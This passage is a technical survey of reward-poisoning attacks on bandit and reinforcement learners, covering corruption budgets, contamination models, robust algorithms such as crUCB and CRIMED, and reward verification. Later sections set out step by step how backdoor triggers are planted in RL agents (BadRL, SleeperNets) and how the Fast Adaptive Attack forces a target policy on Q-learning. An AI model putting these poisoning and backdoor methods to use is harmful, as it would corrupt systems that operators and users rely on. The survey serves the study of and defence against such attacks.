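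The factor of K is unavoidable under attack. Suppose one of a bandit's ten arms always gives 0.5, the other nine always give 0, and the attacker has a budget of 20. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0, and its budget allows this 40 times. Until then the learner receives only zeros, so its choices can't depend on which arm is good. In 200 rounds it can pull at most four arms more than 40 times each. If the good arm is one of the other six, the learner loses 0.5 in at least 160 rounds, for a regret of at least 80. An adversary in the corruption model would have to hide the good arm in every round, whether or not the learner pulled it. Its budget would run out after 40 rounds, during which the learner could lose at most 20.

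With a continuum of arms, KC would be infinite, so the learner has to treat groups of neighbouring arms as one. Smaller groups reduce the reward lost through grouping but leave more arms to protect. If K groups cover a single dimension, the loss from grouping is of order T/K and the loss from the attack is of order KC. Choosing K to minimise the total gives a loss of order √(CT), and Kang and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in this case, even if it knows C. With a budget of 100 and a million rounds, √(CT) is 10,000.

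For an unknown budget C, Wang and colleagues divide the run into phases, each twice as long as the last. The learner first guards against a large budget, then halves the assumed budget each phase until it is about 1. Once the assumed budget falls below C, the attacker may get the best arm dropped. By then the learner has pulled each remaining arm many times, so the attacker can succeed only if a nearly equal arm survives. In a phase of length L, the gap between the two arms is of order KC/L. The phases grow by a factor of C while the assumed budget falls from C to 1, so roughly CL rounds remain. Multiplying the gap by the remaining rounds gives an extra regret of order KC².

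With ten arms and a million rounds, a budget of only 316 brings KC² to about a million, which makes the guarantee worthless. For a learner that knew the budget, KC would be about 3,200. If the poisoned fraction stays constant and the changes don't shrink, C grows in proportion to T, so every bound under attack that depends on C eventually becomes worthless too.

In this case an attack does exist, which the weak guarantee alone would not prove. He, Zhou and colleagues showed that a budget of the order of the learner's clean regret is enough to force linear regret on some bandit. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves that twice the guaranteed clean regret is enough, even with two arms. The phased algorithm's clean regret is of order √T, so a budget of order √T can make its regret linear. In the corruption model, an adversary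 would need a budget proportional to T to do the same to the best algorithms.

The figure of √T therefore applies to learners whose clean regret is of order √T. Wang and colleagues derive the general rule that if a learner guarantees regret of order Tᵃ + Cᵇ, with a between 1/2 and 1, then b must be at least 1/a, because a budget of Tᵃ is enough to push regret up to T. For a = 1/2, the extra term is therefore at least C². A learner with clean regret of T^(2/3) could in principle have an extra term of only C^(3/2), and the attacker would need a budget of about T^(2/3).

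Another of Wang and colleagues' algorithms makes roughly this exchange. It runs about log T copies of the elimination algorithm, each guarding against a different budget, and a second algorithm chooses among them based on their results. One version has regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3). With ten arms and a million rounds, again ignoring constants, this bound stays below T until the budget reaches about 1,000, compared with about 316 for the phased algorithm. But at a budget of 1 the bound is about 32,000, compared with about 3,200 for the phased algorithm.

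Knowing C does not exempt a learner from this trade-off, but it lets the learner buy the right amount of protection.

These budgets are also hard limits that the attacker may not exceed in any run. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, point out that some results, including their own logarithmic attack, limit only the average amount of poisoning over many runs. The difference matters because a learner that usually abandons an arm quickly will occasionally keep returning to it, and an attacker with a hard limit may then run out of budget.

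### Linear bandits and rarely sampled actions

In a linear bandit, each arm has d numerical features, such as those of a film, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has only d weights to estimate, so pulling one arm also gives information about others. Bogunovic and colleagues adapted phased elimination with wider margins to this setting, against an attacker who sees both the arm and the noise in its reward. The extra regret is of order d^(3/2)·C if the learner knows the budget, with a further C² if it does not. He, Zhou and colleagues later reduced the known-budget term to dC, which matches the theoretical minimum.

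Bogunovic and colleagues tested the unknown-budget version on 50 arms with five features each, over 40,000 rounds, with an attack budget of 150. To make the test hard, they started tampering in the first phase in which the learner guarded against less than 150. Over ten runs, the robust learner's average regret was close to that of two ordinary learners, LinUCB (a linear version of UCB) and Thompson sampling. But in the worst two runs, the ordinary learners' regret was still rising linearly at the end, while the robust learner's had levelled off. A series of 40 runs gave similar results. An attack can therefore succeed completely in a minority of runs without this being clear from the average regret.

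They also found a case in which a learner needs neither caution nor knowledge of C. If the options change at random from round to round, as they might when a site has new articles to show, and vary enough, then a greedy learner, which always picks the option that currently looks best, has extra regret of order C log T. This is consistent with the C² rule, which depends on the learner seldom trying some arm. Varied options make even a greedy learner keep gathering information about every weight, so the attacker has to spoil more than a few pulls.

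In the harder problem of adversarial linear bandits, the true weights may also change from round to round, in whatever way is worst for the learner. Algorithms for this problem usually divide each observed reward by the probability of pulling that arm. If the learner pulls an arm 1% of the time, its rewards are multiplied by 100 to make up for the 99% of rounds in which they are missing. In the corruption model this does no harm on average, because a change to that arm's reward has only a 1% chance of reaching the learner. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes how an attacker who sees the action can use its budget only when the learner pulls a rarely sampled arm. A change of 0.4 to the reward of an arm pulled 1% of the time then moves the estimate by 40.

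Di and Gu's algorithm avoids dividing by the probability. It limits how far one reward can move the estimates, with a separate limit for each action, and gives some actions a bonus to cancel the remaining error. For a known budget, its regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without tampering, and the second matches the theoretical minimum. The best earlier guarantee for general sets of actions had a leading term √d times larger. In the corruption model, the second term is √d·C, so letting the attacker see the action first multiplies that term by √d. This settles how regret grows, but the algorithm is practical only for a moderate number of actions. Covering a continuous set in d dimensions takes a number of actions that grows exponentially with d, and finding an efficient algorithm for that case is an open problem.

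False rewards are harder to contain if genuine ones are sometimes extreme. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows noise so heavy-tailed that its variance may be infinite. Its learner limits the influence of any reward far from its prediction, and gives less weight to rewards from actions whose expected rewards are still uncertain, where tampering would do most damage. If the variance is finite, the extra regret is again of order dC. With heavier tails, the factor multiplying C grows with T, because the learner has to accept rewards further from its predictions. The computation per round stays constant, whereas an earlier method had to reprocess all past rewards every round. The paper also gives versions that don't require C to be known, but by the rule about clean regret, these can't keep regret sublinear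 against every budget.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) obtains a bound that looks much better than all of these, with extra regret that grows only like √C in the corruption model for a finite set of actions. The tampering in this setting changes the losses themselves, so regret counts the altered losses rather than the original ones. Lykouris and colleagues also define regret by observed rewards. Wang and colleagues note that regret by observed reward and regret by true reward differ by at most 2C. This difference hardly matters for a bound that already includes C, but it can be much larger than a bound that includes only √C. Measured by true reward, a loss of order C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues point out that if two arms have a gap of 1 and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess and loses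 about C/2.

### Checking a few rewards

All these guarantees weaken as C grows, and none holds against an attacker who can change every reward. Rangi and colleagues avoid this limit by changing the threat model. In any round, their learner can use extra resources to see the true reward, through a secure channel or an audit that the attacker can't tamper with. The attacker still sees every pull and may have an unlimited budget.

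The simplest algorithm checks every reward while it looks for the best arm, then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards. The checks keep false rewards from reaching the learner during the search, and later ones have no effect. With two arms of means 0.8 and 0.5 and a million rounds, ordinary elimination needed about 1,260 pulls of each arm. A learner that checked all 2,520 of those rewards, about 0.25% of the total, would have regret of about 380 against any attacker. In general, the expected number of checks grows like log T divided by the square of each gap, and regret stays logarithmic. Rangi and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least order log T checks to keep regret that low against every attack.

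The number of checks the learner will need is unknown in advance. A gap of 0.03 instead of 0.3 would require 100 times as many, and in an unlucky run the search might never end. Rangi and colleagues therefore also give a version of UCB that mixes checked exploration with ordinary pulls.

A fixed allowance of checks gives weaker protection. With V checks shared among K arms, the learner can't reliably tell apart two arms whose gap is smaller than about √(K/V). If the attacker has an unlimited budget, the learner's worst-case regret over T rounds is therefore at least of order T√(K/V). For two arms, 2,500 checks and a million rounds, that is about 28,000, leaving out a constant. The regret of 380 above is lower because it is for a gap of 0.3, which is easy to detect, rather than the hardest gap.

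When both the checks and the attacker's budget are limited, the two protections can work together. Secure-BARBAR, a version of Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, uses its checks early to get a trusted average for each arm, then limits how far the arm's observed average can move from it. Regret rises with C until C reaches about T√(K/V), then stops rising because further tampering can't move the averages beyond that limit. This guarantee holds in the corruption model, since BARBAR depends on hiding its choices. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for the attack model when the learner knows C, but leave open the case where C is unknown.

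Verification is the only one of these defences whose guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the attack, but it requires a source of true rewards that the attacker can't tamper with. A shop might check a sample of sales against its bank records, but a site that learns from anonymous ratings may have nothing to check them against.

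## The fraction of steps poisoned

A limit on the poisoned fraction ε restricts how many rewards an attacker may change, but not how much each one may change. This kind of limit suits feedback in which most records are sound and some are worthless, such as survey answers. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, cite estimates that between 1% and 30% of survey responses are careless or inattentive, most often 8% to 12%.

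The statistician Peter Huber proposed the usual model in 1964. If an arm's true rewards follow a distribution F, the learner's observed rewards follow the mixture (1 − ε)F + εG, where G can be any distribution. Each observed reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise false, and a false reward can be as extreme as the attacker likes. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) adapted this model to bandits in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*.

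### Three meanings of ε

A paper that lets an attacker poison an ε share of the rewards may mean any of three limits:

- Each step is open to tampering with probability ε. The attacker decides what the false reward will be, but chance decides when it can send one. Altschuler and colleagues use this limit, as do Sasnauskas and colleagues.
- The attacker may tamper with εT of the T steps, and chooses which ones.
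- The attacker may tamper with at most an ε share of each arm's rewards, counted at every point in the run. Niss and Tewari use this limit.

In the earlier 1,000-step run, the learner pulled the first arm (true mean 0.8) 50 times and the second (true mean 0.5) 950 times. With ε = 5% and changes of 0.4, the three limits have these effects on the first arm:

| Limit | False rewards among its 50 pulls | Fall in its average |
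|---|---|---|
| 5% probability at each step | 2.5 on average | 0.02 |
| 5% of all steps, chosen by the attacker | 50 | 0.4 |
| 5% of each arm's rewards | 2 | 0.016 |

Only an attacker who chooses the steps can make the first arm look worse than the second. The learner pulls the first arm so rarely that 5% of the run covers every one of its pulls. Over a million steps it would pull that arm about 100 times, so poisoning 0.01% of the steps would be enough. The single false reward that steered a UCB learner in Jun and colleagues' longest test was 0.00001% of the run. If the attacker can choose the steps, no constant fraction ε is low enough to protect a learner with sublinear regret, because in a long enough run εT will exceed the number of times the learner pulls the arms the attacker wants to suppress.

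The per-arm limit rules this attack out. With a 5% limit, the attacker can't change any of an arm's first 19 rewards, because a single false one would exceed the limit. The limit is a reasonable model of careless survey respondents, who appear on every arm, but an intruder with access to the reward records has no reason to spread its changes so evenly.

Even when ε is the probability of tampering at each step, attackers can differ in what they know. Altschuler and colleagues compare three kinds. An oblivious attacker fixes the distributions of its false rewards in advance. A prescient one knows every true reward, past and future, and which steps it will be able to change. A malicious one can also target particular rewards, such as the highest, provided that the overall probability of tampering stays at ε. The learner needs the same number of pulls against the prescient attacker as against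 the oblivious one, so knowing the future does not help the attacker. Choosing which rewards to falsify helps by up to a factor of about two.

### Converting a fraction into a total budget

An attacker who changes at most a fraction ε of the rewards in a run of T steps, each by at most b, needs a total budget C of at most εbT. If the poisoned steps are random, this bound holds on average. With ε = 10%, b = 0.4 and a million steps, C can reach 40,000. In a run ten times as long, it can reach 400,000.

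Guarantees that add C to the regret are therefore of little use when a constant fraction of steps is poisoned. With C = 40,000 and a gap of 0.3, the elimination algorithm with widened margins would need about 267,000 pulls of each arm to drop the worse one, even if nobody tampered with the rewards and we ignore the margin for chance. Those pulls would use more than half of the million steps and give a regret of about 80,000. In a longer run, the learner needs the same share of the steps to drop the worse arm, so its regret per step never falls. If b has no limit, neither does C, and these guarantees don't apply.

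### Learners that average and learners that discard extremes

If an attacker shifts a fraction ε of an arm's rewards by x, the arm's average moves by εx. A learner that averages its rewards therefore responds in the same way to shifts of 0.4 at 10% of pulls and shifts of 4 at 1% of pulls, since both move the average by 0.04. In the example, an attacker who changes only the first arm's rewards must lower its average by more than 0.3 to push it below the second arm's. If the attacker poisons 10% of the first arm's pulls, each poisoned reward must fall by more than 3.

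Large false rewards do less damage to a learner that discards extreme rewards. Suppose it has 100 rewards from the first arm, spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, and the attacker replaces ten of them with −10. The plain average falls from 0.8 to −0.28. If the learner first removes the lowest 10% and the highest 10%, it discards all the false rewards and ten genuine high ones, and the average of the rest is about 0.79. Replacing the ten rewards with −100 would lower the plain average to −9.28 but leave the trimmed one at 0.79. Small changes can survive the trimming, but they do little damage. The harm therefore depends on ε and how widely the genuine rewards are spread, and the product εx no longer measures it.

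The median, which discards everything but the middle value, works similarly. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a salary survey whose true answers can range from zero to a million dollars. If 10% of the answers are false, the mean can be wrong by about $100,000 even when the false answers stay within that range. By their formula, the median stays between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the true salaries, which are probably close together.

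This protection depends on false rewards looking unusual. If the rewards are clicks, a false 0 is identical to a genuine 0, so trimming can't identify it. The median is even worse, because it is 1 for every arm that earns clicks more than half the time and so can't distinguish between those arms.

### When nobody can tell which arm is better

If the attacker can poison a large enough fraction of steps, no learner can reliably identify the better arm. Suppose two arms pay 0 or 1, with means of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker can change the reward at each step with probability ε. Whenever it can, it changes the better arm's reward to 0 and the worse arm's to 1. At ε = 1/6, the better arm's observed mean is 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the worse arm's is 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 = 0.5. Both observed means would also be 0.5 if the arms were swapped. The learner's data would have the same distribution in both cases,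 so collecting more would not help it find the better arm.

In general, the observed means meet when (1 − ε) × gap = ε, so ε = gap/(1 + gap). For the gap of 0.3 in the running example, the limit is about 23%. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states the general rule that nobody can tell two distributions apart in Huber's model if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and it equals the gap for arms that pay 0 or 1.

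Below the limit, a learner that picks the arm with the higher observed average will be right, given enough data, but it may be unable to confirm this. At ε = 10%, the attack on the arms above produces observed means of 0.54 and 0.46. True means of 0.489 and 0.511 could produce the same figures if the attacker had pushed in the opposite direction, so the second arm might be slightly better. The learner could rule this out only if it knew the gap was 0.2. Without that knowledge, it would lose only about 0.02 in reward per step by choosing the wrong arm.

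The limit is lower if the attacker can choose which of an arm's rewards to falsify, because it can skip rewards that already have the value it wants. Niss and Tewari show that sublinear regret can be impossible once ε exceeds the smallest gap. In their example, the attacker turns 0s from the worse arm into 1s and leaves the better arm alone. Tampering with both arms halves the fraction required. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker can bring both to 0.5 by changing a tenth of the better arm's rewards from 1 to 0 and a tenth of the worse arm's from 0 to 1.

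Fractions below the limit still slow learning. Altschuler and colleagues measure this with an effective gap, which is the difference between two arms' medians minus the unavoidable error in estimating each of them. The number of pulls needed grows with the inverse square of the effective gap. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, poisoning 10% of steps causes an unavoidable error of about 0.14 per arm. This reduces a gap of 0.5 to an effective gap of 0.22, so the learner needs about five times as many pulls to find the better arm as it would without poisoning. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) ranks arms by their means instead, but also has to assume that the best arm's lead is larger than the unavoidable errors.

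### UCB with trimmed averages

Niss and Tewari build a robust version of UCB, called crUCB, by replacing the ordinary average with one that discards extreme values. The user supplies α, an upper bound on the poisoned fraction, and σ₀, an upper bound on the noise in the rewards.

1. Pull each arm once.
2. Calculate a robust average of each arm's observed rewards.
3. Add a bonus of σ₀/(1 − 2α) × √(4 log t / N), where t is the current step and N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm.
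4. Pull the arm with the highest sum and return to step 2.

The robust average can be a trimmed mean or a shorth mean. The trimmed mean removes the lowest α share and the highest α share of an arm's rewards and averages the rest. The shorth mean averages the rewards in the shortest interval that contains a 1 − α share of them. The shorth mean keeps more of the data than the trimmed mean, and may do better when the false rewards lie on one side of the genuine ones but not far from them. An earlier learner, by Kapoor, Patel and Kar, uses the median.

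With the trimmed mean, crUCB has a guarantee under the per-arm limit if

ε ≤ α ≤ gap / (4 × (gap + 4σ₀√(6 log T))),

where the gap is the smallest in the problem. Regret is then at most 8σ₀√(KT log T), for K arms, plus 15 times the sum of the gaps. This is the rate at which ordinary UCB's worst-case regret grows when there is no attacker, and the size of the false rewards does not appear in it.

The condition is strict, though. For rewards between 0 and 1 it becomes α ≤ gap/(4 × (gap + 4)), so with a gap of 0.3 the guarantee covers fractions of up to 1.7%. The shorth mean's guarantee covers only up to 0.8%. An attacker under the per-arm limit needs 15% to make the two arms indistinguishable, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the range below that. For larger fractions, up to a quarter, Niss and Tewari outline a weaker bound with an extra term proportional to αT, which allows the learner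 to keep choosing a slightly worse arm for the whole run.

Their simulations went well beyond the strict condition. The intended application was education, where students might rate explanations on a ten-point scale and a course with 1,000 students counts as large. Each run had five arms and 1,000 steps, with an average rating of 9 for the best arm and 8 for the others. At each step, the attacker had a 5% or 10% chance of being able to tamper with the rating. It drew false ratings at random from ranges that lowered the best arm's average and raised the others'.

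Both versions of crUCB were only slightly affected, and the median learner did about as well. The best of the learners designed for adversarial rewards did worse as the fraction rose. Setting α somewhat too high reduced performance only slightly, even with no tampering, so a user who is unsure about contamination can reasonably assume some. The choice of σ₀ had a larger effect on performance.

These results are the main evidence for crUCB at such fractions, because the theory does not cover them. With these settings, the guarantee requires a fraction of less than 1%, and the regret bound is over 1,900, which is higher than the regret of 1,000 for a learner that never pulled the best arm. The attack was also mild, and Niss and Tewari acknowledge that it did not use all the power their model allows.

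A harsher test put all the false rewards in the first 5% or 10% of steps, as an attacker who can choose its steps could do. Every learner did badly, although two of those designed for adversarial rewards partly recovered. Early in such a run all of an arm's rewards are false, so trimming a tenth of them leaves the average just as wrong. Niss and Tewari considered adding BARBAR, which they thought could cope with the attack, but its first epoch would have lasted all 1,000 steps, and it would have explored at random throughout.

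### False rewards of any size

*CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) works out how low regret can go when each step has probability ε of giving a false reward of any size. The analysis uses the attack that makes a worse arm's rewards look as much as possible like those of an arm at least as good as the best one. The less evidence each observed reward gives about which kind of arm it came from, the more often the learner has to pull the arm. Any learner that performs well on every such problem must pull each worse arm at least (log T)/D times in the long run, where T is the number of steps and D measures the evidence per reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two tampered reward distributions.

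For normally distributed rewards, D is zero unless the gap exceeds 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. When D is zero, regret can't stay logarithmic.

| Poisoned fraction ε | Smallest gap a learner can detect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 40% | 1.93 |

Sasnauskas and colleagues test bandit learners, including crUCB, with up to 40% of steps poisoned. At 40%, any success with gaps between the arms' mean rewards below about two standard deviations depends on the attackers being limited in ways other than the fraction of steps they can poison.

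An attacker also makes very large gaps less helpful. If one reward in ten may be false, a single low reward is weak evidence against an arm, however low it is. At ε = 10%, the formula for D is at most about 1.76, so over a million rounds the learner has to pull even a very bad arm about eight times, where an ordinary learner might give up on it after one or two.

The algorithm, also called CRIMED, first pulls every arm a set number of times. After that, it pulls the arm with the lowest index. An arm's index rises with the number of times it has been pulled and with the distance between its median and the highest median. As T grows, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound exactly for any fraction below one half, if the rewards are normally distributed with a known variance and every gap exceeds the minimum.

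The learner needs to know an upper bound on ε below one half. If half the rewards may be false, the learner can't tell whether an even mixture of rewards from a good distribution and a bad one comes from a good arm with bad rewards added or a bad arm with good rewards added. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without such a bound, no learner can guarantee logarithmic regret.

The experiments with CRIMED used three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1% of the rewards were false. In the harsher tests, the false rewards centred on 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best. A shift of −21 at 1% of pulls lowers the best arm's average by 0.21, to 0.79, while the second-best arm's average rises to 0.99. Over 10,000 steps, a learner that used plain averages had linear regret, while CRIMED's regret stayed logarithmic and was lower than that of an earlier robust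 version of UCB. The plain learner also performed well when the false rewards were mild enough to leave the order of the averages unchanged.

The evidence for CRIMED is strong under its assumptions, but those assumptions exclude many real rewards. The median equals the mean only for symmetric distributions, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open how to handle asymmetric ones. CRIMED also assumes that the tampered steps are chosen at random. If the attacker could choose them, it could falsify most of the rewards from a rarely pulled arm and move that arm's median anywhere.

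### Hidden triggers at tiny fractions

The lowest fractions in the literature come from trigger attacks, also called backdoors. The attacker trains the agent to behave normally until a particular signal appears, such as a small pattern on the screen, and then to take a harmful action. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.002% or 0.003% of the training steps (20 or 30 in every million) to plant triggers in agents learning four Atari games.

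| Game | Steps poisoned | Score without the trigger, relative to a normal agent | Fall in score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 85% |
| Qbert | 0.002% | 94% | 76% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 99% | 76% |

In all four games, the agent took the attacker's chosen action every time the trigger appeared.

Changing 0.003% of the rewards could not do this by itself. If the steps were chosen at random, moving an arm's average reward by 0.3 at that rate would require changing each poisoned reward by 10,000. Cui and colleagues' attacker controls much more than the reward. It uses a simulator of the game to estimate when a wrong move would hurt the agent most, and poisons only those steps. On each one, it adds the trigger to what the agent sees and overrides the agent's action. It alternates between forcing the target action with a positive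 reward and forcing some other action with a negative one. After training, it has to insert the trigger again whenever it wants the agent to fail, which in these tests meant between 0.5% and 5% of the states the agent saw. An attacker who could not override actions was less successful.

The percentage is also a share of all training steps, most of which don't involve the trigger. The trigger pattern never appears in the ordinary game, so the agent sees it only with false rewards and gets no genuine rewards to offset them. The trigger is like a bandit arm that the learner pulls 30 times in a million steps, with the attacker falsifying the reward every time. An untargeted attacker has a harder task, because it must make the agent play badly in ordinary states, where genuine rewards keep arriving. The 0.003% figure therefore doesn't show how many rewards an untargeted attacker would need to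 change.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, object that an attacker is unlikely to have a copy of the victim's environment if it is proprietary. They also tested a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. The trigger worked 99% of the time in Breakout, but only 47% in Qbert and 0.2% in a highway-merging simulation.

Their own attack changes only observations and rewards. After an episode ends, it picks some of the steps at random and adds the trigger to them. It then rewrites the reward at each of these steps so that the target action looks best whatever happened afterwards, and adjusts the reward at the step before so that the agent's normal performance doesn't suffer. In six environments, including a driving task and a trading task, the agent always took the target action when the trigger appeared, and its normal performance was at least 96.5%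 of an unpoisoned agent's. The attack tampered only while the agent was not yet taking the target action every time, which reduced the poisoned fraction to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task.

The rewritten rewards must cancel out the agent's expected future rewards, so they can be very large. Rathbun and colleagues call this the attack's main limitation, because a victim who checks the rewards for outliers might notice them.

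## Limits on each change, and which policies can be forced

Very large false rewards are easy to notice, so an attacker may have to keep every change within a per-step cap b. In a bandit, an attacker who leaves the target arm's rewards alone can still succeed if b exceeds the gap between the best arm's mean reward and the target's. In a task with several states, small changes can add up over many steps, which helps the attacker. But an action can also lead to later rewards so high that the attacker can't make it look bad within the cap.

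### Thresholds on the per-step cap

Zhang and colleagues work out how large b has to be for an attack on Q-learning. Their running example is a row of four squares with a goal at the right end. The learner moves left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. If the learner moves left in the leftmost square, it hits a wall and stays put. The best policy is to go right everywhere, but the attacker wants the learner to hit the wall whenever it is in the leftmost square and to go right in the others.

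With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward k steps away is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. Going right from the leftmost square is worth 0.3851 in total, while hitting the wall once and then going right is worth 0.2466. The attacker has to make up the difference of 0.1385.

An attacker who adds b to every reward raises an action's value by b + γb + γ²b + …, which equals b/(1 − γ), or 10b here. Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack within the cap can shift the learner's estimates further than this in the long run. The attacker could therefore raise the value of hitting the wall and lower the value of going right by at most 10b each, a combined shift of 20b. If b is less than 0.1385/20, or about 0.0069, the attack must fail.

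In general, an attack is impossible if b < (1 − γ)d/2, where d is the target action's largest shortfall in any state. The learner might still learn a policy that is neither the best nor the target. It is certain to learn the best policy if b is also below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest difference, in any state, between the values of the best and second-best actions. In the example, both thresholds are 0.0069.

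An attack always exists when b exceeds (1 + γ)d/2, which is 0.132 in the example. The attack that proves this has four steps.

1. Calculate the true value of every action in every state.
2. In each state where the attacker wants a particular action, raise that action's value by b/(1 + γ) and lower the others by the same amount. This closes a shortfall of up to 2b/(1 + γ), which is more than d.
3. Work out which rewards would produce the new values. An action's reward is its value minus γ times the value of the best action in the next state.
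4. Give the learner those rewards instead of the true ones.

No value changes by more than b/(1 + γ), so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ) times that amount, which is b.

The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one when γ = 0.9, and 199 times when γ = 0.99. The theorems don't establish whether an attack will succeed when the cap is between the two, but some do. Suppose the cap b is 0.11, and the attacker adds 0.11 whenever the learner hits the wall and subtracts 0.11 from every other move. Hitting the wall forever is then worth 0.1, while going right from the leftmost square is worth only 0.007. Going right still looks best in the other squares, so the attack succeeds even though the cap is below the upper threshold of 0.132.

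Given these thresholds, Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against poisoning by designing rewards so that the best action is far better than the alternatives. This helps only if the attacker's cap stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both thresholds by ten, but it may also let the attacker hide changes ten times as large.

### Why adaptive attacks are faster

The attack above is non-adaptive, because each change depends only on the current state and action. Such an attack can take a very long time even when the cap is high. The attacker can't teach the learner anything in the leftmost square until the learner reaches it, but the false rewards make going right look best in all the other squares from the start, so the learner moves left only when it explores.

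In the experiments, the learner chose a random direction 10% of the time, so once it preferred to go right, it went left on 5% of its moves. Suppose it starts on the square beside the goal and returns to that square each time it reaches the goal. Zhang and colleagues' equations then give an average of 20 moves to reach the second square from the goal, 420 to reach the third, about 8,000 to reach the fourth and about 153,000 to reach the fifth. Each extra square multiplies the time required by about 19, so the time grows exponentially with the number of states.

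An adaptive attacker also watches the learner's table of values. It can make moving left look good until the learner has reached the far end and learned to hit the wall, and then make moving right look good in the other squares.

The Fast Adaptive Attack does this for any list of states in which the attacker wants particular actions.

1. Sort the list so that the states farthest from the start come first.
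2. Find the first state on the list where the learner does not yet prefer the action the attacker wants.
3. Draw up a temporary policy that takes the quickest route to that state. In that state and those before it on the list, the temporary policy uses the attacker's chosen actions.
4. Wait for the learner's next move. If the move follows the temporary policy, raise its reward just enough to put the action's value above the alternatives. Otherwise, lower the reward just enough to put the action's value below that of the recommended one. Make no change if the values are already in the right order.
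5. If the change exceeds b, reduce it to b. Then return to step 2. Once the list is complete, use the target policy in place of the temporary one.

The order of the list matters. If the attacker began with the second square from the left, the learner would learn to move right from that square and then rarely reach the leftmost one.

How much the attacker has to change the reward depends on how quickly the learner updates its table. Suppose the value of going right is 0.38, and the value of hitting the wall would be 0.25 after the next genuine update. To push the second value above the first, the attacker has to raise it by a little over 0.13. The learning rate in the experiments was 0.9, so nine-tenths of any change in the reward was added to the value in the table, and adding 0.15 to the reward would be enough. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker would have to add more than 1.3.

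If b is large enough that the attacker never has to reduce a change, the expected number of steps on which the learner's policy differs from the target is at most

kSAH/(1 − x) + (A/(1 − x)) × (A/x)ᵏ × D.

Here k is the number of states on the list, S is the number of states in the task, A is the number of actions, H is the maximum episode length and x is the probability of exploring. D is the expected travel time, by the quickest route, between the two states that are farthest apart. The bound is exponential in k. In a grid world, D grows no faster than S², so the bound is polynomial in S if H grows no faster than S and k grows no faster than log S.

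The row of squares does not meet that condition, because the attacker wants a particular action in every square. The attack still took much less time than the bound. Zhang and colleagues tested rows of between 3 and 12 states with a cap of 2. The time required grew linearly with the number of states for the Fast Adaptive Attack, and roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found. Their proof does not use the order of the list, which may be why the bound is so loose.

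The original row comes from running each attack 1,000 times and counting the steps, out of 100,000, on which the learner's policy differed from the target.

| Attack | Per-step cap b | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, refined by a second learner | 1 | 13 |

The non-adaptive figure is close to the roughly 8,000 steps the learner needs to reach the leftmost square by chance. The difference in caps explains little of the contrast, since raising the cap to 1 improved the best non-adaptive attacks only slightly. But adaptive attacks need large changes to be fast, and with a cap of 0.1 they were no better than non-adaptive ones. A cap of 1 allows changes ten times as large as the penalty for an ordinary move in this task, so anyone inspecting the rewards would almost certainly notice them.

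The second learner in the table is a reinforcement learner that Zhang and colleagues trained with the TD3 algorithm to adjust the attack. They also tried it on a 10 × 10 grid, where each move again gave a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gave 1. The harder of their two target policies was a path of chosen actions with the square farthest from the start in the middle. The Fast Adaptive Attack led the attacked learner to that square first and took about 1,000 steps to force the whole policy, while the refined version took about 500. When they trained the second learner without the Fast Adaptive Attack as a starting point, it never forced the whole target policy on the grid or on two longer rows.

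These speeds depend on an unusually well-informed attacker, which knows the environment and the learning algorithm and sees the learner's table at every step. The refined version also trained for up to 5 million steps, so the attacker would need a working copy of both the learner and the environment.

### When false rewards must stay in range

A per-step cap limits how much the attacker can change each reward. When rewards are clicks or star ratings, the false reward must also lie within the permitted range. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) examine tasks with T episodes of H steps each, where every reward lies between 0 and 1. They also require the attacker to leave the reward unchanged whenever the learner takes the target action because, as in a bandit, changing those rewards would take a total budget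 proportional to T.

They prove that, under these rules, an attacker who changes only rewards can't force every policy. In their example, which we can picture as two rooms, each episode lasts two steps.

| | Reward for staying | Reward for moving to the other room |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.25 | 1 |
| Room B | 0.6 | 1 |

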